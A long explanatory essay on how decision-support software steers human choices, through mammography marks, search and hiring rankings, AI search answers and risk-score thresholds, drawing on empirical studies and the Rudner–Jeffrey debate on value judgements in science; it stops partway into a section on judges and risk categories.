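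The test was also unusually hard for the software, which missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the trial. By the researchers' counts, cancers made up between 8% and 25% of the cases the software left blank in each of the trial's test sets, but a third of those in the new set. Nobody told the readers about this change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said the marks were more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

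The readers may have been relying on a habit that had served them well. In the original trial, when the computer had marked nothing on a healthy woman's mammogram, readers who were unsure about it tended to move towards the right answer if they saw the computer's output. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the lack of a mark on a doubtful area reassured them. The same reassurance does harm when the doubtful area is a cancer. The researchers also think that some readers stopped searching early, but they cannot tell from their data which happened more often.

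### Help for some readers, harm for others

The trial provides a fairer comparison, because the same people read the same cases with and without the computer's marks. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed it in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* to see whether its average effect of zero came from opposite effects cancelling out. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of cancers recalled and specificity is the share of healthy women not recalled. A reader who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They then used regression models to estimate how marks changed the chance of recalling a cancer for each combination of ability and difficulty.

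For the 44 weaker readers, marks raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, marks lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). In total, the weaker readers made roughly 32 more correct detections on the easier cancers, and the strongest made roughly 13 fewer on the harder ones.

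The software's pattern of errors may explain this. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it was most likely to leave a cancer unmarked where a good reader's careful search mattered most. The missing marks could do less harm to weaker readers, who missed most of the hard cancers anyway.

The finding about strong readers needs some caution because the analysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also picked out the six strongest readers by their scores without marks. Some people reach the top of any such list partly by luck and would do worse on another reading, with or without marks. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence.

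### Replacing the marks with words

If cues did harm only by drawing the eye to one place, a message beside the image should be safer than a mark on it. Patterson and Kunar tested such messages on 152 students in four experiments. Each student looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained one. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software classified the image as showing cancer, reading either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In the other two, every image had a message, so the students also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The software was right two-thirds of the time.

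Overall, students still missed more cancers when the software had not detected them, even though no mark drew their attention elsewhere. Their beliefs about the image must have affected how hard they searched or how they judged what they saw. The gap was larger when every image had a message. Explicitly saying there is no cancer seems to discourage people more than silence does. However, one of the experiments with selective messages showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers could not explain. Students missed the fewest cancers when a definite message appeared only on suspicious images.

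These experiments had no group without software, so the results cannot show how much of the gap between detected and undetected cancers came from the help of correct messages and how much from any harm done by missing or wrong ones. The participants were also not radiologists.

Explicit labels are already in use. In Germany's screening programme, some radiologists could see in their list of cases which ones the AI had classed as normal before they opened the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that some of them read all the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, largely because the two programs did not display each other's annotations well. These radiologists were using the AI's label to decide how to examine a woman's images before they had seen them,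 and the researchers had to change their analysis because of this.

### Current AI

Today's software is much better than the ImageChecker, and readers often benefit from it. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), readers examining images from a swallowed camera found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with AI and 86.4% without it. With AI, however, they recorded only lesions that the software had flagged, so the software in effect limited what they could find. Even so, few patients would give up a detection rate close to 99% for a more independent reader.

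The trade-off was less favourable in breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) compared radiologists' decisions on 758 examinations, half of them cancers, with and without AI marks and scores. With AI, the radiologists recalled 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, but cleared 86% of the healthy women instead of 67%. They found 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms. The AI alone flagged fewer cases than the radiologists did, and their flagging rate moved towards the AI's, from 59% to 46%. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study 20 years earlier differed in the same direction, with fewer cancers recalled and slightly fewer false alarms.

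Marks sometimes widen a search instead of narrowing it. Radiologists who find one tumour sometimes stop looking for others, a habit known as satisfaction of search. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) found that AI marks on liver scans helped to offset this habit, and sensitivity rose with no loss of specificity.

Eye tracking shows more directly where people look. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI spent longer on the lesions and looked at less of the breast, yet were more accurate. In the 2026 study itself, which used chest X-rays, marks also led readers to the lesion sooner, but the readers then examined more of the lung. Marks therefore tend to shorten the search, but the effect depends on the task and the display.

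### When readers disregard the marks

Cues do not always steer people strongly. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists often did not recall women whom AI had flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examines this trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms. If any of them flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided together whether to recall the woman.

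AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 54,991 women, including 5,480 whose cases went to discussion. The last column of the table is the product of the two percentages before it.

| Who flagged the case | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
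| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists recalled women about three times as often when one colleague had flagged the case as when only the AI had. But the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar gap for invasive cancers alone, with 13% for women flagged only by the AI and about 3% for those flagged by one radiologist.

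The figures do not quite establish that the radiologists should have recalled many more of the AI's cases. The few women they recalled were presumably those whose images looked most suspicious, so the cancer rate among the others could be much lower. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's cases may have contained less obvious signs, in which case a low recall rate need not reflect distrust.

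A fairer test is whether the radiologists applied the same standard to everyone. They recalled more than half of the women flagged by both colleagues, although only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. If more than about 2.5% of the women they did not recall after an AI flag had cancer, they were undervaluing the AI. The researchers plan to count the cancers that appear between screenings, which should help to answer this.

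A randomised experiment also found that readers scrutinise AI closely. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed cases that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

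Distrust may not be the only reason, because in half of the cases the radiologists did not know who had made the marks. Many of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

People's under-use of marks rules out the strongest claim about cues, that a person will act on whatever a machine highlights, but it is much weaker evidence against steering by omission. A radiologist can check a mark in seconds by looking at the spot, but checking an unmarked image means searching all of it, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce. People can therefore be sceptical of marks and still depend on their absence. The radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study rejected 193 of 394 false marks, almost half, but in 32 of the 52 cases where the first reader, human or AI, had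 missed a cancer, they missed it too. Those cancers were probably hard to see, and the study had no group that read the images without an earlier reading, so it is unknown how many the radiologists would have found unaided.

Experience seems to help people resist false marks in particular. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans. When AI wrongly marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. In the British mammography trial, however, the strongest readers seemed to lose the most accuracy on cancers that the software usually missed, since skill at judging a suspicious spot doesn't help if the reader never examines it.

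Radiologists do not always under-use AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that general radiologists in one study recalled 10.4% of women when they used an AI-driven workflow, compared with 9.06% without it, and that the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. These figures imply that screening found about four cancers per 1,000 women instead of three. The Swedish radiologists may have missed a similar gain. In both countries, the AI's effect depended heavily on how readily people acted on what it flagged.

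## Filtering and ranking the options people consider

A radiologist can see the whole breast on a mammogram, whether or not software has marked anything on it, but many information systems can't show people everything. A job advert may draw thousands of applications and a web search may match millions of pages, so software removes some items (filtering) and puts the rest in order (ranking). The software doesn't recommend any of them, and a person still makes the choice.

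Ranking an option low can have almost the same effect as removing it, because people often don't look that far down the list. A recruiter can still find the applicant in 80th place, unlike one the software has rejected, but only by scrolling that far. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites data showing that the first three search results received 62.3% of clicks and the first page 88.6%.

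### A model of position bias

People choose items near the top of a list more often than they choose the same items lower down. This is called position bias. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) gives the standard model for clicks on search results, which applies equally well to other choices:

P(choosing an item at rank *k*) = P(examining rank *k*) × P(choosing the item after examining it)

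The first probability depends only on the rank, and the second only on the item and what the person is looking for.

Suppose Khan and Lopez are equally good applicants, and a recruiter who reads either application has a 20% chance of offering an interview. The recruiter has a 90% chance of reading the application ranked first and a 30% chance of reading the one ranked sixth. If Khan is first and Lopez sixth, Khan's chance of an interview is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% and Lopez's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Swapping their ranks would reverse these chances, even though the recruiter applies the same standard to every application. To match Khan's chance from sixth place, Lopez would need an application with a 60% chance of earning an interview when read. Filtering out Lopez's application would reduce its chance of being read to zero, and a low rank has nearly the same effect when people read only the top of the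 list.

Ordinary click records alone can't measure position bias, because the items at the top are usually better. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proposes swapping the results at two ranks for a small share of users, so that the same items appear in both positions. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes such swaps on a site where customers look for professionals to hire. Position bias was large, but much smaller than estimates from data without random swaps.

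The simple model assumes that rank affects only whether people look. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a version that adds "trust bias", in which people click on high-ranked items against their own preferences because they trust the ranking. The chance of a click becomes α*ₖ* × *R* + β*ₖ*, where *R* is the chance that the user prefers the item, α*ₖ* is the weight of that preference at rank *k*, and β*ₖ* is the chance of a click at that rank if the user does not prefer the item. Earlier tests suggest that this version is more accurate. A recruiter who trusts the ranking treats first place as a favourable opinion of the candidate, so a ranked list can work as a recommendation even when the AI makes no explicit one.

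### Search rankings and undecided voters

The best-known evidence that order alone can change people's choices comes from five experiments that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015 (included in Epstein's 2023 testimony to the US Senate). Participants read short biographies of election candidates and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine and voted again.

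In four of the experiments, Americans judged the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 real web pages, listed six to a screen. One group saw the pages ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. The fifth experiment recruited undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, which had three main candidates.

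Epstein and Robertson's main measure is the percentage increase in the number of people voting for the candidate favoured by the ranking they saw. If that number rises from 100 to 140, the increase is 40%, even if the 40 extra voters are a small share of all participants. The table therefore also gives the rise in percentage points, calculated from the published counts. It leaves out the control groups.

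| Experiment | Votes for the favoured candidate, before and after | Increase in votes | Rise in vote share | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 31 to 46, of 68 | 48.4% | 22 points | 75% |
| San Diego 2 | 30 to 49, of 68 | 63.3% | 28 points | 85% |
| San Diego 3 | 30 to 41, of 68 | 36.7% | 16 points | 100% |
| United States, online | 701 to 961, of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 points | 91.4% |
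| India | 728 to 805, of 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 points | 99.5% |

Comparing the two orders directly gives a cleaner measure of steering. In the online American experiment, about 45% of each group favoured Gillard before the search. Afterwards, she had 70% of the votes in the group that saw the pages most favourable to her first, and 33% in the group that saw them last. Changing the order of the same pages therefore made a difference of 37 percentage points.

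Few participants seemed to notice the bias. In the third San Diego experiment and the online one, the researchers disguised it by swapping the third result with the 28th, so that a page favouring the other candidate appeared near the top. The awareness figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, then looked for words such as "biased" in their comments. Someone who noticed the bias and didn't mind would count as unaware. Noticing it did not appear to protect people. The votes of the 120 online participants who showed awareness moved by 45.0%, compared with 36.3% for the rest, although the first figure is imprecise.

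The effect has held up in later experiments. Epstein and colleagues found a 39.0% increase using the 2015 British election, and 8.1% of participants showed awareness of the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested people without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, and found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, which did not disguise the bias, 38.2% of people noticed it. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a 51.5% increase from the order of YouTube videos.

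All of these replications come from Epstein's own group. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a separate test using lists of up to ten results whose order varied in bias. The bias predicted opinion changes only when participants clicked through to an article. This result fits the position model, in which rank matters because it affects what people read, although people who click may differ from those who don't.

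The experiments may also not closely resemble real elections. A list that runs from the page most favourable to one candidate to the page most favourable to the other is probably much more one-sided than most real search results. Participants in the British replication could not change the search terms, and the Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates beforehand. The Indian experiment was more realistic, and its effect was much smaller. Epstein and Robertson also report a 19.8% increase for India after excluding 56 people who moved against the ranking, but excluding only those people was bound to raise the figure.

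The experiments measured votes immediately after the search, so they don't show whether the changes last. Epstein and Robertson estimate how close an election must be for a search engine to decide it by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the proportional increase in votes. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a 25% increase, rankings could overturn a margin of 2 percentage points. With the 10.6% increase from the Indian experiment, the margin would be about 0.8 points. Both calculations assume that the effect lasts until election day despite everything else voters read and hear.

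### Shopping and hiring

Order had much less effect in a shopping experiment that also tested explicit persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

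When a search engine moved sponsored books towards the top without saying so, people chose them 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. When a chatbot put them first in a row of suggestions but described them neutrally, people chose them 26.8% of the time. This rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them. People found it very hard to spot the favoured books, with average accuracy of about 3% in the search group, 4% with neutral suggestions and 18% with persuasion.

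The difference from the voting experiments probably has to do with how well people already knew what they wanted and how easily they could compare the options. Frequent readers know their own tastes and can judge a book's description in seconds. Someone with no view on Australian politics has 30 long web pages to read and little reason to prefer one to another.

Hiring falls in between. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people to act as employers and to pick and rank four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual workers. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers chose lists in which most of the women ranked low. Participants saw the site's own order, a random order, or a "fair" order that moved women up. The table shows how often a woman was the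 first choice.

| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The change had more to do with rank than with gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the men, now in the minority, were also chosen more often when they ranked higher. For moving jobs, they were the first choice 17.3% of the time in TaskRabbit's order and 25.8% of the time in the fair order.

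Qualifications still mattered. In the researchers' statistical model of first choices, a candidate's rank had more influence than the number of completed tasks or the share of positive reviews, but less than the reliability score. The order also had less effect on which four candidates people picked than on their first choice. For moving jobs, women's share of all four picks rose only from 23.3% to 28.5%. An employer who interviews several people is therefore less influenced by the ranking than one who hires the first choice.

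All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so participants could easily have looked at everyone. The researchers had told them that an algorithm ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job well, using full résumés that participants couldn't see. Much of the effect may therefore have come from trust in the ranking. Participants had some reason for that trust, but it was misplaced when the order was random.

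Explicit recommendations seem to be more powerful than order alone in hiring too. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates with help from simulated AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the candidates were equally qualified men of different races, and participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. These results do not show what order alone would have done, so the book experiment, which tested both, is better evidence on that comparison.

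### AI answers above the results

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the list of results. The answer draws on a handful of sources, so it filters as well as ranks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI answer and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the answer in about 1% of those visits. The study was observational, and the questions that trigger an AI answer may need less reading anyway.

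A randomised experiment at *The Washington Post* avoids this problem. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive with or without AI answers that each cited up to five articles. The answers redirected people's reading. The share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, while the share that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14.

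They did not narrow it, however. The average reader's consumption covered the equivalent of 5.55 equally weighted topics instead of 4.58, and the ten most popular topics took up 36.7% of it instead of 40.7%. This is good evidence that AI search does not have to confine people to fewer subjects. But the measure treats an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. They also measured topics, not viewpoints, so a reader could have learned about more subjects while getting only one side of each.

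The choice of sources matters more when people don't open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search. It also describes an experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were wrong.

*First Impressions* (2026) reports a shopping experiment with 278 people in which AI summaries influenced judgements more when people read them before customer reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, so they may have underestimated how much the summaries affected them.

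### Options that never appear

People can still read the pages that a biased ranking places lower down. In the British election experiment, a banner warning people that the results were biased cut the increase in votes from 39.0% to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages. If software removes those pages altogether, a warning can't lead people to read them.

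The results also rarely show when a filter has left out good options. A recruiter eventually learns that someone on the shortlist was a poor choice, but seldom learns that a rejected applicant would have been a good one. A filter can produce a shortlist of ten strong candidates and still have rejected the 20 strongest, so checking the filter requires information from outside the list.

People can also end up not knowing what options they have. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared three tools for finding live events: a conventional search tool with filters, a chatbot, and a combination of the two. People who had only the chatbot took longer and found worse options. The study's explanation is that filter menus show people what is available, while a blank chat box makes them guess. The combined version worked about as well as the conventional tool, so the problem was the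 lack of menus rather than the chatbot itself.

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had final authority, but AI was helping to write the job requirements, draw up interview scoring guides and summarise conversations with candidates. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of the information that recruiters use. Interviews with 22 people can't show how many hiring decisions would have been different without AI, but they do show why a recruiter might not think of these steps as part of the decision.

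Job seekers also seem to care more about who makes the final decision than about who makes the first cut. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reported an experiment in which job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring processes. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human decision after AI suggestions raised the probability of choosing a process by 0.287, and a human decision after AI screening raised it by 0.257. Yet the two processes are very different for applicants whom the AI screens out, because no human considers their applications.

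The extreme case is a system that gives a single answer. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* describes an experiment by Epstein's group with a simulated voice assistant. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 72.1% after one set of biased answers and by 98.6% after three. These increases were much larger than in most of the ranking experiments. But the answers themselves were biased, so the missing alternatives don't explain all of the difference.

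### How many options to show

An assistant that shows 500 options instead of one gives the user more to decide but leaves them most of the work of choosing. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off for a shopping assistant. The user describes what they want, and a more precise description takes more effort. The assistant then shows *n* products, and the user picks the best. The aim is to maximise the value of that product minus the effort of describing and searching, where search effort is proportional to the logarithm of *n*.

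A vague request leaves many features open, such as price and style, so the list of options has to cover different combinations of them. The best list length therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, though usually slowly. Dong and colleagues give a best length of 15 products for an example with 15 features, although the growth rate they quote implies nine or ten. If the assistant only samples from its beliefs about what the user wants, the user often does best with a fairly detailed request and several options. If the assistant can give extra weight to what the user said, the user does best to rely on either describing the product or searching the list, whichever takes less effort.

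Because the model uses a logarithm, going from 5 options to 10 adds as much effort for the user as going from 50 to 100. That may be realistic for glancing at headphones, but not for reading job applications, where each one takes about as long as the last. If effort rose faster with the number of options, the best list would be shorter. The model also assumes that the assistant acts only in the user's interest. If a seller pays for places on the list, the length that suits the assistant may be quite different, and a longer list gives the user more chance of finding something the seller did not want to promote.

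### The case for filtering

Although these effects are strong, people would not necessarily choose more freely without filters. *Better Together* (2025) describes a recruitment drive for four technical jobs that attracted 4,323 applicants. At five minutes each, reading every application would take 360 hours. A recruiter with 40 hours could read about one in nine, and which ones they read might depend on the order of arrival, alphabetical order, or how tired they were.

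Those selections are arbitrary too. Epstein and colleagues cite research showing that candidates gain votes from being first on a ballot, even with no algorithm involved. An alphabetical list is also a ranking, although it looks neutral. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), which deals with the order in which screeners meet candidates, cites a study of 30 million grading records from the teaching platform Canvas. According to that study's title, it found widespread sequential bias and a system-induced disparity by surname initial.

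A good filter can do much better than that. In the recruitment drive, some recruiters drew up shortlists using reports from AI-conducted interviews, and others did not have the reports. The hiring managers who held the final interviews did not know which candidates had been chosen with the reports, and those candidates passed about 20 percentage points more often. But the experiment included only the 1,108 applicants who had completed the AI interview, so it can't show how many good candidates were among the three-quarters who had not. The recruiters also made the shortlists themselves, so the result is evidence for giving recruiters better information, not for letting software choose the shortlist alone.

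*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that those made by human recruiters were fairer to both genders than those made by AI matching alone. The lists became even fairer when the recruiters deliberated more.

Arbitrary selection also has one advantage over a consistent filter, because its mistakes can differ from one employer to the next. If each employer reads a random 20% of applications, someone who applies to ten employers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will read their application. If all ten use the same filter and it rejects that person, the chance is zero, even if the filter is better on average than reading at random.

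## Scores, thresholds and the value judgements inside an analysis

A filter needs a rule for what to remove, often a score with a threshold. Software that removes nothing can also use thresholds, for example to colour a hospital patient's name red or to class a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The doctor or judge still sees every case and receives no recommendation, so these systems stay within the information stages. But somebody had to decide how much risk counts as "high", and the evidence about a case can't settle that by itself.

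### Where to draw the line

Suppose software at a child-protection hotline estimates the probability *p* that a child is in danger, and flags the call if *p* is high enough. Flagging a safe child is a false alarm, with a cost of C_FP: an investigation frightens a family and takes up a social worker's time. Failing to flag a child in danger is a miss, with a cost of C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

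- flagging the call: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- not flagging it: *p* × C_FN

Flagging is better when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule:

flag the call when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. The costs need not be financial, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

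If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A child with a 20% risk is therefore "low risk" under the first threshold and "high risk" under the second, though the facts about the child are the same. Flagging all of 100 such calls produces 80 false alarms, and flagging none produces 20 misses. If the errors are equally bad, flagging all the calls does 80 units of harm and flagging none does 20, so it is better not to flag. If a miss is nine times as bad, the harms are 80 and 180, so it is better to flag.

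The calculation also works backwards. Anyone who sets a threshold of *t* to minimise harm has treated a miss as (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they thought about it that way. A threshold of 0.25, for example, implies that a miss is three times as bad.

Leaving the threshold at its default still involves a value judgement. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. Engineers can also change the threshold through the training data. To move it from 0.5 to 0.1, Elkan's formula requires them to keep only one in nine of the examples without the outcome. Someone who saw only the finished classifier couldn't tell that this step reflected a judgement about harm. Elkan argues that changing the training data in this way often works poorly, and recommends estimating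 probabilities from the original data and weighing the two errors in a separate step.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the formula counts. A German credit dataset that researchers use for testing assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. With those costs, a bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Elkan criticises the accounting behind these figures, but correcting it leaves the threshold unchanged. Both figures are losses to the bank. Counting the refused applicant's loss as well would raise the threshold, so more people would get loans. The European Union's highest court held in 2023 that producing such a score may itself count as a decision when lenders rely on it heavily.

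### Can the analyst leave the judgement to others?

An obvious remedy is to show the hotline worker "20%" instead of "high risk". Philosophers of science argued about essentially this proposal in the 1950s, though with scientists in mind.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their reasoning, not only when they choose a topic or let their biases show. He reasoned that a scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

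Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires such judgements and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict from the scientist can't suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for every less serious use. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each weigh the consequences.

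Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and that this hypothesis is uncertain too. Jeffrey responded that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to the view of science he was discussing and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that the view doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

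Jeffrey seems to be right on the narrow logical point. A person can be 20% confident that a child is in danger without first accepting some further claim about that confidence. But before a risk tool can display any number, its developers have to choose the data, the variables, the statistical model and the outcome to predict, and then judge that the result is good enough to release. They could average over several models instead of picking one, but they would still have to choose which models to include.

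These choices matter more when the reasonable options disagree more. If every sensible model estimates a child's risk at between 18% and 22%, the choice of model makes no difference to a worker whose threshold is 10% or 50%. But if sensible models give anything from 5% to 20%, the choice determines whether a worker with a threshold of 10% thinks the case needs attention. Showing the worker the whole range would help.

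Heather Douglas, a philosopher who has done much to revive Rudner's argument, goes further than Rudner. Douglas argues that in research that informs public policy, value-free science is "unacceptable science", rather than an ideal or an illusion. In a 2009 passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, Douglas urges scientists to weigh the possible social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof to match. For Douglas, values can properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not themselves evidence. A drug company's need for a safe product, for example, is no reason to think the product is safe.

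Critics of this argument try to separate belief from action. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, which suggests that a scientist could accept a claim for research without judging it safe to rely on. This is a fair defence of a physicist testing a law that has no particular use yet, but it hardly applies to a risk tool, whose categories exist to help someone act.

Rudner's argument therefore holds for categories, and Jeffrey never disputed that part. Anyone who turns a probability into "high risk" for practical use has weighed the possible errors against each other. Jeffrey's remedy of reporting the probability returns that judgement to the official, but the developers still choose the data, the model and the outcome it predicts. Douglas's advice that analysts should do the weighing themselves is less convincing where they can hand over a usable probability,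 because a legislature or a judge has a better claim than a software company to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime.

### Choosing what to predict

Developers of child-protection tools choose which outcome to predict before the software can estimate a probability. Agencies often don't know which children were in danger, so developers train the software on outcomes that agencies do record. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) mentions two such outcomes, another hotline call about the same child and placement in foster care.

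An investigation can change how likely these outcomes are. Suppose investigators have always visited families after a certain kind of report and have usually helped. Few of the children went into foster care, so software trained on the records could give the next such family a low score. The score would accurately predict what happens under current practice. But a worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know what will happen without an investigation, and a low score could lead the agency to stop the visits that had kept these children safe.

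The right target also depends on what the agency wants to achieve. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments* distinguishes tools that find the riskiest cases from tools that find the cases most responsive to help. If the agency has little to offer a family in severe trouble, the first kind of tool may rank that family near the top and the second kind may rank it much lower.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the tool in Allegheny County, which scores every child connected with a call and shows the worker the highest score. Showing the highest score sensibly gives priority to the child most at risk, but it also tends to give large families higher scores. If each child had an independent 5% chance of scoring 18 or more, the highest score would reach 18 for 5% of families with one child and 19% of families with four. Siblings' scores are surely related, so the real difference would be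 smaller.

The tool labels a call a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's foster-care score is 18 or higher. The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. If the highest score is 17, the worker can make that decision alone. The threshold therefore changes how hard it is to disagree with the tool, as well as how the case looks, so the system does more than provide information.

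Another display comes from a field experiment in child protection, which shares the title *Better Together* with the recruitment study. The display lists each child's score, emphasises the highest, and plots how often children with each score were removed from home within two years. This comes close to Jeffrey's proposal, because workers see frequencies instead of only a category. But officials decide which children to remove, so a worker who reads the plot as the risk of abuse is partly seeing officials' past decisions.

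### Judges and category boundaries

Courts offer some of the best field evidence on whether categories influence officials. Defendants just above and just below a boundary have almost the same score, so if judges treat them differently, the category is probably the reason, and the difference is close to a direct measurement of steering.

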